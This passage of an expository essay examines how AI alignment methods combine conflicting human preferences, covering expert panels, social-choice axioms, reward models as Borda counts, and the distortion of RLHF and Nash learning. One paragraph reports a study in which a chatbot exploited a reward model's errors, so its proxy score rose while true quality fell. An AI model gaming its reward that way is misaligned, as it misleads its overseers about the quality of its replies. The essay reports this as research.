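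Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality better than the original scores suggested. That may be right, but easier criteria raise any model's score, and language models decided which criteria needed rewriting. Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics. Those by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' rubrics contained. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, so a long list of generic considerations may be enough to score well. It is safer for an evaluator comparing aggregation methods to trust a rubric's ranking only where it stays the same under reasonable changes to the rubric's wording.

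### The highest score a method could get

However the experts give their scores, their own inconsistency sets a noise ceiling. Suppose their scores have a reliability of 0.64. Let the real differences between replies have a variance of 64 and the random errors a variance of 36, so that the scores have a variance of 100. Now take a perfect method that returns the real quality of every reply. Its covariance with the experts' scores is 64, because random errors are unrelated to quality and add nothing. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

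64 / (√64 × √100) = 64 / 80 = 0.8

In general, the highest correlation a method can reach with expert judgements is the square root of the reliability of those judgements. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a method with a correlation of 0.72 has reached 90% of what was possible. An evaluator who compares it with a perfect 1 will underrate it.

Two experts with this reliability would have a correlation of only 0.64 with each other. A method can therefore agree with an expert better than a second expert does, as in EigenBench, and still be some way from perfect. Averaging the judgements of four such experts increases the reliability to about 0.88, by the formula given earlier for combining questionnaire items, and raises the ceiling to 0.94.

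The ceiling holds only if the method's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. A model trained on the same experts' ratings can learn their quirks and exceed the ceiling, so an evaluator should be suspicious of a correlation above it. Evaluators can also use the calculation to infer a minimum reliability from an observed correlation. If the errors in *Chain of Alignment* were unrelated, its correlation of 0.841 implies that the clinicians' average ratings had a reliability of at least 0.71.

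### What an average of experts hides

The calculation treats all disagreement between experts as error, but some of it may arise because they apply different standards. Suppose five behavioural psychologists give the firm rule 9 out of 10 and a talk about the boy's reasons 5, while five family therapists do the reverse. Both replies average 7, so the evaluator would report a tie, although every expert had a clear favourite. With six psychologists and four therapists, the firm rule would win by 7.4 to 6.6.

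In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least five years' experience in the relevant field scored about 300 product ideas. Their agreement on exact scores was often close to chance, and sometimes worse. Yet a language model shown some of an expert's past scores usually predicted that expert's other scores better than a model shown colleagues' scores. That would be unlikely if the experts were scoring at random, so many of them must have had fairly stable standards of their own.

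Hirota and colleagues also report that the experts agreed more on which ideas were above average. They measured this by dividing the number of ideas that both experts picked by the number that either picked. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third on this measure, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The study tested business ideas rather than moral questions, though it would be surprising if experts agreed more about values than about market size.

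Experts can disagree even about which values a person holds. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), six specialists, including anthropologists and economists, read 12 two-hour interviews with people in China and picked out the main values each person expressed. Their agreement was 0.389, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers took a majority vote and treated the top three values as the ground truth for each interview. Those three values don't show whether the specialists were nearly unanimous or narrowly divided. All four language models in the study chose "security" more often than the specialists did. The models may be biased, or the specialists may have missed something, and the majority vote can't show which.

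Consulting a single expert avoids disagreement among experts, but it makes that person's values the standard. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would say. Other medical ethicists might reject her principles as well as her verdicts.

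Choosing a panel is also a value judgement. Of the experts who wrote the *MoReBench* rubrics, 74% were men and 55% were from the United States. The researchers who ran the experiments with GPT-4 and Appiah's column assembled a panel of "ethics experts" that included four pastors, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A secular philosopher and a religious parent might disagree about whether pastors belong on the panel. An evaluator can't avoid this choice, but she can explain it, publish each expert's scores separately, and check whether the winning method changes when she leaves out one school of thought.

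## Axioms as the reference

An evaluator who uses axioms doesn't need a panel. She names a property that any acceptable method should have, such as never ranking a response below one that everybody likes less, and works out whether the method has it. An axiom covers every possible profile, so one profile on which the method violates the property is enough to fail it. Passing requires a proof, because a method that satisfies the property on every profile tested could still violate it on another.

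*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) recommends using axioms as the reference when people legitimately disagree and their votes are not just noisy reports of one truth.

A single good result doesn't show that a method satisfies an axiom. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) distinguishes "The rule must be Pareto-efficient" from "The outcome must be Pareto-optimal". In the homework example, a rule that ignores the votes and lists the options alphabetically returns A, B, C, which agrees with the majority on every pair. But it would return the same list if all 100 people ranked C first, so the rule is not Pareto-efficient.

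### Five axioms

Write w(a, b) for the share of people who prefer option a to option b.

*Pareto optimality* (or unanimity) requires the result to rank reply a above reply b if w(a, b) = 1, meaning everyone prefers a to b.

*Majority consistency* requires the result to rank a first if more than half of the people do. It has two stronger versions. Condorcet consistency requires the result to rank any Condorcet winner first. Pairwise majority consistency covers the whole ranking. If some ranking places a above b exactly when w(a, b) is above ½, the result must be that ranking.

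*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if each person ranks a and b in the same order in both of two profiles, the combined ranking also orders them the same way in both. For example, the choice between a firm rule and a talk about the boy's reasons shouldn't depend on what people think of a third reply.

*Clone robustness* requires that entering the same idea twice neither help nor hurt it. A group of options are clones if nobody ranks any other option between them. Adding or removing a clone may change which of the clones wins, but must not change whether one of them wins.

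*Strategyproofness* means that no one can get a result she likes better by submitting a false ranking instead of her honest one, whatever rankings the others submit.

### Why a reward model counts Borda scores

To test a reward model against these axioms, an evaluator needs to know what rule it follows. Suppose the model can give each response to a prompt its own score r, with no constraint linking the scores, and has unlimited comparisons in which every pair appears equally often. Training then minimises

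L(r) = −Σ w(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs

Halpern and colleagues prove in three steps that the result ranks responses by Borda score. The first step is to ask how the loss changes as r(a) rises. For each rival b, the w(a, b) people who prefer a pull its score up and the others push it down. The slope comes to

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − w(a, b)], summed over all rivals b

Each term is the share of people the model predicts will prefer a to b, minus the share who actually do. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the average of the model's predicted shares for a must equal the average of the real ones, which is a's Borda score.

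To compare two responses in the last step, let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(b)) over all the responses b, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher f(r), and therefore a higher r. The proof assumes the loss is minimized at finite scores. This assumption fails if, for example, everyone submits the same ranking, because the model can then always reduce the loss by widening the gaps between scores.

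The homework example shows how strange the fit can be.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 49% | 67% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, but the averages exactly match the Borda scores. For example, B's predicted shares of 67% and 82% average 74.5%, which is its Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

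### The homework profile as a test

The unrestricted reward model satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to that option. So a does at least as well as b against every third option and also beats b, which gives it a higher Borda score.

The model fails majority consistency because B wins even though A is ranked first on 51 of the 100 ballots. It also fails both stronger versions of the axiom on the same profile.

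Now suppose the 51 people who rank the responses A, B, C switch to A, C, B. Nobody has changed the order in which they rank A and B. But A's score is still 51%, C's is now 50% and B's has fallen to 49%, so A overtakes B. The model therefore fails independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The 51 could also make that change dishonestly, and A would win if 48 of them pretended to like B least. Strategyproofness requires only that no single person can gain by lying, so a counterexample needs a closer contest. Suppose 47 people sincerely rank the responses A, C, B, four rank them A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A and B tie at 51%, and any one of the four can break the tie in A's favour by falsely ranking B last. Such lying matters more in a public consultation, which campaigners might join, than with hired raters who don't know how others voted and may not care who wins.

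Clones are probably the most serious problem in practice. Every ballot ranks C directly after B, so the two are clones, and B wins only while C is on the list. Clones can also help A. If C is replaced with a slightly worse copy of A that everyone ranks directly after A, A wins with 75.5% against B's 49%. Whoever chooses which responses the raters see could therefore decide the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

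Language models produce such copies constantly, because their samples cluster around a few ways of answering. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the axiom that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues (2025) designed for this case. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly equal rewards, and the rewards of other responses must not change much. The standard reward model fails this version too. The proposed repair weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearest to it, so ten paraphrases share the weight of one answer.

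The homework example shows a limit of the repair. The proof assumes that a small change in the text changes the votes only slightly, but all 100 people prefer B to C. Suppose the weights are ½ for A and ¼ each for B and C. B's weighted score, counting its comparison with itself as a tie, is ½ × 49% + ¼ × 50% + ¼ × 100% = 62%. A's is 50.5%, so B still wins. The method also requires someone to choose a measure of which responses are close.

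Some of these failures count more heavily against a method than others. Borda's rule favours replies that most people find acceptable, so a developer might want the model to break majority consistency here, though critics answer that the rule rewards bland replies. It is harder to justify a result that depends on how many copies of an answer the software happened to generate.

### When the model has to generalise

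A model with a separate score for every response can't score a new one, so real reward models calculate the score from features of the text. This can make them violate even Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice. They represent each response as a list of numbers *x* and calculate the reward as a weighted sum, r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, with the same weights θ for every response. They assume that each person's preferences also follow such a formula, with personal weights.

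Suppose the features are firmness and warmth. Two thirds of the raters like both and value a point of each equally. The other third dislike a point of firmness three times as much as a point of warmth, though they dislike both. All the raters judge 100 pairs of replies that differ by one point of firmness, 100 pairs that differ by four points of warmth, and one pair in which reply S has one point less firmness and two points more warmth than reply R. Everyone prefers S, because the first group loses one point of value from the change in firmness and gains two from the change in warmth, while the second gains three and loses two.

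Raters favour the firmer response two to one when the gap is one point, so the model learns a weight of about ln 2 = 0.69 per point of firmness. They favour the warmer response by the same margin when the gap is four points, so the weight for warmth is only about 0.17 per point. S then scores roughly −0.69 + 2 × 0.17 = −0.35 relative to R. The votes on the last pair raise this only to about −0.31, because they are one comparison among 201. The model therefore ranks R above S, although every rater prefers S. A model with a free score for each response would have ranked this pair correctly.

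Ge and colleagues prove that any linear model fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency if it minimises a loss from a broad family of convex functions, including the standard one. In their counterexample, just two types of voter rank all six responses. A later paper found an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds with the corrected value.

Every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts also fails Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that uses unanimous preferences as well, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the rule starts with each response's Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats by majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it finds the responses that some set of weights could place there,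 given the positions already filled and every unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. With *m* responses, this takes on the order of m² feasibility checks. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and winner monotonicity.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They explain that disagreement between voters penalises large differences in reward, which limits the differences the model can assign. The largest differences go to the comparisons that affect the loss most, and these may not include a pair that voters rank unanimously.

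They also prove that linear models recover Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, when the differences between compared options are equally large and spread evenly in all directions. The firmness example doesn't meet these conditions. If the warmth pairs had also differed by one point, both weights would have been about 0.69 and S would have won. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under the idealised conditions.

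Unanimity matters more when there are fewer voters. Hundreds of raters will rarely all agree about a pair of responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy treat the principles in a constitution as the voters. With only three principles, say helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better on all of them, and a reward model that scores the other higher is clearly wrong.

### How often it happens

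These theorems show that violations are possible, but not how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) counts violations on real votes and examines how much a linear model would have to change to satisfy the axioms.

A linear model cannot produce some rankings. If three replies have firmness 0, 1 and 2 and no other features, a linear reward can rank them from softest to firmest or the reverse, but it cannot place the moderate reply first. Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction, called slack, to each reply's score. Their first program finds the smallest total slack with which the scores match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it drops some of them. The program always has a solution, whereas the Copeland rule returns nothing if no linear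 model can match all the unanimous preferences.

The corrections don't help with responses the model hasn't seen, so only the linear part can be used on new ones. A second program therefore also penalises each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. In simulations with 11 voters ranking 50 options described by 25 features, this program violated the fewest preferences, and its lead over a standard linear reward model grew as the voters disagreed more.

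For real votes, they used the AI mediator's data, which contain 2,710 elections with five people ranking four statements. In each trial, they sampled 500 elections and represented every statement by 768 numbers.

| Linear model | All preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| First program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
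| Second program | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The standard model reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences. This is a real but infrequent defect, and it could appear this often only because the groups were small. Judging by the percentages, about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, which would be very unlikely in a group of 500.

The models differ mostly in how often they reverse majority preferences, and those reversals are less clearly errors. A perfect Borda count would also reverse some majority preferences. An evaluator who prefers broad acceptability to narrow majorities has no reason to count the 22.71% against the standard model.

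Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in violations, which is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or 92% of the original violations. But they calculate the rates over the same preferences that their programs take as constraints. The programs fit 768 weights to at most 3,000 pairs, and they are designed to reduce the same violation count that is used to evaluate them. A fairer test would count violations in elections that were not used to fit either model.

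### From the reward to the reply

Even a proof about a reward model doesn't cover the chatbot trained on it. Standard training rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for drifting from the model it started as. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this compromise: the probability of a reply *y* becomes proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(β r(y))

where π₀(y) is its probability before training and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Training raises the probability of replies with higher Borda scores by a larger factor, but the starting point still matters.

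In the homework example, all 100 people prefer B to C, and the reward model scores B about 1.51 higher, so it satisfies Pareto optimality here. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of B against C by about 4.5. If the chatbot wrote C ten times as often as B before training, it will still write C more than twice as often as B afterwards, even though everyone prefers B. Doubling β would make B about twice as common as C, but it would also magnify any error in the rewards.

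Some methods skip the reward and apply a voting rule directly to the chatbot's replies. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a chatbot whose replies, on average, at least half of people would prefer to any rival's. For a single prompt, and with no penalty for drift, this is the voting rule called maximal lotteries. It always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, so here it would return A. If majorities run in a circle, it picks at random among several replies. Adding exact copies of a reply doesn't affect the result, though adding near-copies can.

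### No method passes everything

Two famous theorems show that no method can satisfy all the attractive axioms.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is a dictatorship: one particular person's ranking always prevails. Majority voting on each pair fails, for example, when three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle instead of a ranking. Arrow showed that every other way of deciding each pair separately also fails to produce a ranking in some cases, unless it violates Pareto optimality or is a dictatorship.

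Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for strategyproofness in the 1970s. If a rule returns one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

| Rule | Pareto optimality | Majority consistency | Irrelevant alternatives | Clones | Strategyproofness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
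| Schulze | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Dictatorship | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |

The dictatorship passes the most tests, which is a good reason not to grade methods by the number of axioms they satisfy.

Both theorems have exceptions, because they assume that people may rank the options in any order, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's also excludes chance. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use both exceptions in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. A random dictatorship draws one participant by lot and follows her preferences. A participant can't gain by lying, because her lie matters only if she is drawn, and then it can only hurt her. In the homework example, this method returns A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if everyone's preferences are linear in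 the same features, a single model can give each person the same average benefits as the lottery. They also prove that voting separately on each two-way choice the system will face is strategyproof. Each vote records only which option a person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

Their methods also satisfy a condition they call unanimity, which is weaker than Pareto optimality because it applies only when everyone has exactly the same preferences about everything. Two papers that both claim unanimity may therefore have proved different things.

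### Who chooses the axioms

Since no method passes every test, someone has to decide which axioms matter. The example of the five parents who gave 0, 0, 30, 60 and 180 minutes of computer time shows how hard this can be. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes a family of rules that raise each person's distance from the result to a power *p* and minimise the sum. Setting *p* to 1 or 2 gives the median (30 minutes) or the mean (54) again. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest distance counts, and the result is 90, halfway between the extremes. The paper calls this last version Rawlsian and recommends it where minorities need special care.

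But if each parent wants an answer as close as possible to their own, the median is strategyproof. The parent who wants 180 minutes can't move it by asking for 300, whereas under the Rawlsian rule the same lie raises the answer from 90 to 150. An evaluator who insists on strategyproofness will choose 30, one who insists on protecting the worst-off person will choose 90, and further mathematics can't settle which axiom to give up.

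Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that combining people's judgements "merely relocates" moral decisions rather than avoiding them. Someone still decides who takes part, how to record their views and which properties the procedure should have. Even axioms that seem harmless can be controversial. One example is anonymity, the condition that it makes no difference who cast which vote. Baum and Slavkovik point out that people's background and experience shape their moral perspectives, so it sometimes matters who is voting. If parents who have lived through the same fight should count for more on the homework question, a good method would have to violate anonymity.

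They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters should be decided by the individual, not the group. A parent could reasonably say that how strict to be in her own home is such a matter, and that the assistant should ask her instead of polling 100 strangers. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can always guarantee both Pareto optimality and even a minimal version of this condition.

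The best reply is that an explicit choice is easier to criticise than a hidden one. A developer who fits a reward model has chosen Borda's rule, including its sensitivity to duplicate answers, perhaps without knowing it, whereas a published list of axioms lets critics see exactly what was assumed. Baum and Slavkovik largely accept this, since the most they hope for is a process that states its assumptions and stays open to revision. People can also disagree less about axioms than about the original question. Those who will never agree about how strict a parent should be may still agree that a duplicate answer shouldn't decide the result. But choosing between Borda and majority rule may be as hard as the original question.

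Some axioms narrow the options to a single family of methods. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Researchers often cite this as a reason for AI systems to do the same. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and it assumes that people's utilities are the right things to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal.

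### Good rules, bad ballots

An axiom relates the result to the ballots, so it can't reveal a problem with the ballots. Suppose raters are in a hurry and all prefer the longer of two replies because it looks more thorough. Pareto optimality requires the method to rank the longer reply higher, even if its advice is worse. If those raters would have preferred the shorter reply after reading both properly, a method that broke the axiom by ranking the shorter reply higher would serve them better.

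The same is true of people who never voted. If every customer in the college-admissions example preferred replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a method would have to rank those replies higher to satisfy Pareto optimality. The method could also satisfy clone robustness and strategyproofness, and low-income students would still not hear about the grant.

Rankings also leave out how much people care. The 51 people who rank A first may barely prefer it to B, while the 49 may think A would do real harm. The rankings would be the same if the 49 only mildly preferred B, so all five axioms apply identically to the two cases. Yet in the first case, choosing A would be a serious mistake for the 49, both in their view and in its effect on their lives.

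## Hidden utilities and simulated populations

An evaluator can account for how much people care by assuming that each person gets some amount of benefit, or *utility*, from each reply, and judging a method by the average utility of the reply it picks. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats high average utility as a minimal requirement for a method that serves people who disagree.

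Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. Both populations in this table would cast 51 ballots ranking the options A, B, C and 49 ranking them B, C, A.

| Population | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm majority: the 51 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Lukewarm majority: the 49 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.51** | **0.949** | **0.849** |
| Lukewarm minority: the 51 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
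| Lukewarm minority: the 49 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **0.951** | **0.541** | **0.466** |

With a lukewarm majority, the 51 would be nearly as happy with B, while the firm rule (A) gives the 49 nothing, so B's average utility is 0.949 / 0.51 = 1.86 times A's. With a lukewarm minority, the 49 hardly mind A and the 51 get almost nothing from B, so A's average utility is 0.951 / 0.541 = 1.76 times B's. A reward model fitted to these ballots ranks B first, which is the better reply only for the first population. The mediator's voting rule picks A, which is better only for the second. Because both populations cast the same ballots, no rule that always picks one reply from the ballots can pick the better reply for both.

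### Distortion

The *distortion* of a method is the largest factor it can lose in this way:

distortion = max over all populations of (best achievable average utility / average utility of the method's choice)

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that for some population the method delivers only a third of the possible utility, though it may do much better for most populations.

A rule that uses only rankings can pick an option with far less total utility than another. If 51 voters value A, B and C at 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and 49 voters value B at 1 and A at 0, B's total utility is about 49 times A's, even though a majority prefers A. The ratio grows without limit as the 51 voters' utilities shrink. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best option's total utility and that of the option it picks. Voting theorists usually exclude cases like this one by putting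 everyone's utilities on a common scale, but Gölz and colleagues report that distortion is still high. For any rule that doesn't use chance, it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. The best of these rules counts only first choices, which few social choice theorists would recommend. Borda's rule and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion.

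### What inconsistent answers reveal

Gölz and colleagues get much better results by assuming that people answer with some randomness. In their model, a person prefers reply x to reply y with probability

σ( β (u(x) − u(y)) )

where u is her utility and β measures how reliably she picks the reply she values more. At β = 5, someone who values A only 0.1 more than B picks A 62% of the time, while someone who values it 1.0 more picks it 99% of the time. Across the 100 people, A would win about 32% of its comparisons with B if the majority is lukewarm, and 69% if the minority is. An evaluator could easily tell the two populations apart. At β = 100 everyone answers almost perfectly consistently, both figures return to 51%, and the information about strength of feeling has gone.

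Even inconsistent answers don't fully reveal how strongly people prefer one reply to another, because the curve σ flattens. At β = 5, a utility gap ten times as large moves the probability only about four times as far from one half. Suppose a fifth of people value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value that reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost evenly. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but no method can identify that favourite from one answer per person. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises for any nonlinear curve, even with only two replies.

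By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method working from one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this, and the proof is short. Let L be the slope of σ at zero, which is ¼, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and β. For any two replies, the share of answers that favour x over y is at most

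½ + β ( L × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y )

Let x be Nash learning's choice and y the reply with the highest average utility. Since x wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, the bracket can't be negative. The average utility of y is therefore at most K = L/ℓ times that of x.

Standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both do worse. DPO trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

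| Method | Distortion if the chatbot can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near its starting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least K | at least K |
| Nash learning | K | K |
| RLHF and DPO | more than K, at most K² | can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |

When β is large, the lower bound for RLHF with a free chatbot is about 2K.

These bounds assume unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and the same β for everyone. They also treat each prompt separately, so they leave out the errors a reward model makes when it generalises. They don't help a developer who has no idea what β is, because Nash learning's guarantee falls from 92% of the best achievable utility at β = 1 to 39% at β = 5.

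The exponential loss comes from an unlucky combination of data and starting point. Suppose raters mostly compare reply a with reply c and reply b with reply c, and hardly ever compare a with b. The reward model then fits the comparisons with c well but may rank a and b in the wrong order. If the chatbot almost never wrote c before training and must stay close to its earlier behavior, it can only choose between a and b, and the wrong ranking leads it to choose the worse one.

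Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the replies that raters compare are distributed like the chatbot's own replies before training, a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards has distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. So RLHF looks much safer if developers collect comparisons on replies from the model they are about to train, and the 2025 result alone makes the method look worse than it needs to be.

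Developers could also collect more information. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which two comparisons per person, or each person's choice of the best of three replies, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population under certain assumptions about its structure. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly she feels. A developer who knew the mix could maximise something other than total utility, such as the product of people's utilities. A reply worth 2 to everyone has the same total as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, but a higher product.

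### Planting the answer

Researchers can't observe real people's utilities directly, but they can simulate a population and set its utilities themselves. They assign each simulated voter a utility for every reply, generate votes with a noise model, and run the method on the votes alone. They then compare the method's choice with the best reply according to the assigned utilities. Known-answer tests with real people work similarly, but in a simulation the researchers also control how voters make mistakes.

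With the two populations above and a chatbot that can change freely, unlimited votes would give these results:

| Population | Best reply | β | Reward model picks | Nash learning picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm majority | B | 5 | B | B |
| Lukewarm minority | A | 5 | A | A |
| Lukewarm majority | B | 100 | B | A |
| Lukewarm minority | A | 100 | B | A |

A researcher who tested only lukewarm majorities with β = 100 would report that reward models beat Nash learning, and one who tested only lukewarm minorities would report the opposite. Both simulations would be correct, because each measures how often a method fails if people are like its artificial voters. A researcher can't learn from more simulations whether real parents resemble the lukewarm majority, but she can at least vary the utilities and the noise and report where the ranking of methods changes.

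The best-known early experiments of this kind used a machine in place of the voters. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, to label pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised a chatbot's replies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, because the chatbot had begun to exploit the smaller models' errors. Human raters could hardly have scored enough replies to trace that curve. But a gold model gives each reply a single, consistent score, so the design tests whether training can recover a single target. Testing aggregation this way would require many gold models that score the same replies differently.

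*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses real ratings instead of invented utilities to test whether a system given each user's group memberships can serve every group well. The researchers took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees from a public tasting, treated the ratings as utilities, and generated one comparison per person. They trained each method on some people's comparisons and scored it on other people's ratings. For each method, they report the worst distortion among six overlapping groups.

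| Method | Coffee study | Study with artificial respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Different choices for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one choice for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Serving every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning raised the average for the whole population of coffee drinkers, but it left the worst-served group worse off than if the researchers had ignored the votes. This is more troubling than a theoretical worst case because it happened with fairly ordinary disagreements about coffee. The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret because Brodkey and colleagues required every method, and the benchmark, to stay close to serving the coffees equally often, so no coffee could make up more than about 73% of servings. They also chose the groups partly by judgement, after seeing some of the data.

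The artificial respondents in the other study came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. Brodkey and colleagues drew each answer's rating separately and combined the draws into 1,497 respondents. Separate draws lose the connection between a real person's ratings, such as when someone who marks harshly gives all six answers low ratings. The study shows that the method also works on a second set of numbers, but it adds little evidence about people, for the same reasons that apply to other language models posing as participants.

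### Planting a value beneath a habit

A simulated voter can also have reasons for her votes. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented user who chooses between AI assistants that differ in a deep value, such as avoiding harm or correcting past mistakes, and in a surface feature, such as formal or informal language. In the examples a model sees, the user's preferred value always comes with the same surface feature. She might always choose a harmless, formal assistant over a fair, informal one. The test question swaps the surface features, and the model must predict whether she would choose the harmless, informal assistant or the fair, formal one. The score is the share of test questions on which the model picks the assistant with her preferred value.

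Nine language models each answered about 12,000 questions after seeing 5, 20 or 40 examples. They followed the value 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 25%, and telling them to look for the deeper value raised it only to 33%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

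The models may not have been making a mistake. The examples fit "she likes formal language" as well as "she wants to avoid harm", and the second answer is correct only because the researchers gave the user that value. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. In their human checks, participants identified the intended choice in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. No group of people had to work out the value from the examples, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

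The benchmark tests inferences about one user and doesn't combine anyone's judgements, but an evaluator could adapt the design. She could create 51 artificial parents who value discipline and 49 who value understanding, and write the training replies so that the firm ones are always short. Then she could test each method's target on long, firm replies and short, exploratory ones. A reward model that had learned to prefer short replies would fail this test, even if it was very accurate on the original replies. The test would catch an error that no check on the ballots can find, as long as the evaluator thinks to vary the right surface feature.

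### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Averaging utilities requires assuming that a utility of 0.9 is as much benefit to one person as to another. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish this. A person's choices show how she ranks her own options, and perhaps how large one gap is compared with another, but multiplying all her utilities by ten would not change her choices. If Robbins is right, distortion is a ratio of two quantities that nobody can measure. But people seem to make rough comparisons all the time, and hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for one child than a dull afternoon is for another.

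The usual reply is to normalise, meaning to rescale everyone's utilities by the same rule before adding them up. One rule sets each person's best option to 1 and her worst to 0. Another makes each person's utilities sum to 1.

| Rescaling | Lukewarm majority: A and B | Lukewarm minority: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 and 0.949 | 0.951 and 0.541 |
| Best is 1, worst is 0 | 0.51 and 0.745 | 0.51 and 0.541 |
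| Utilities sum to 1 | 0.189 and 0.428 | 0.618 and 0.218 |

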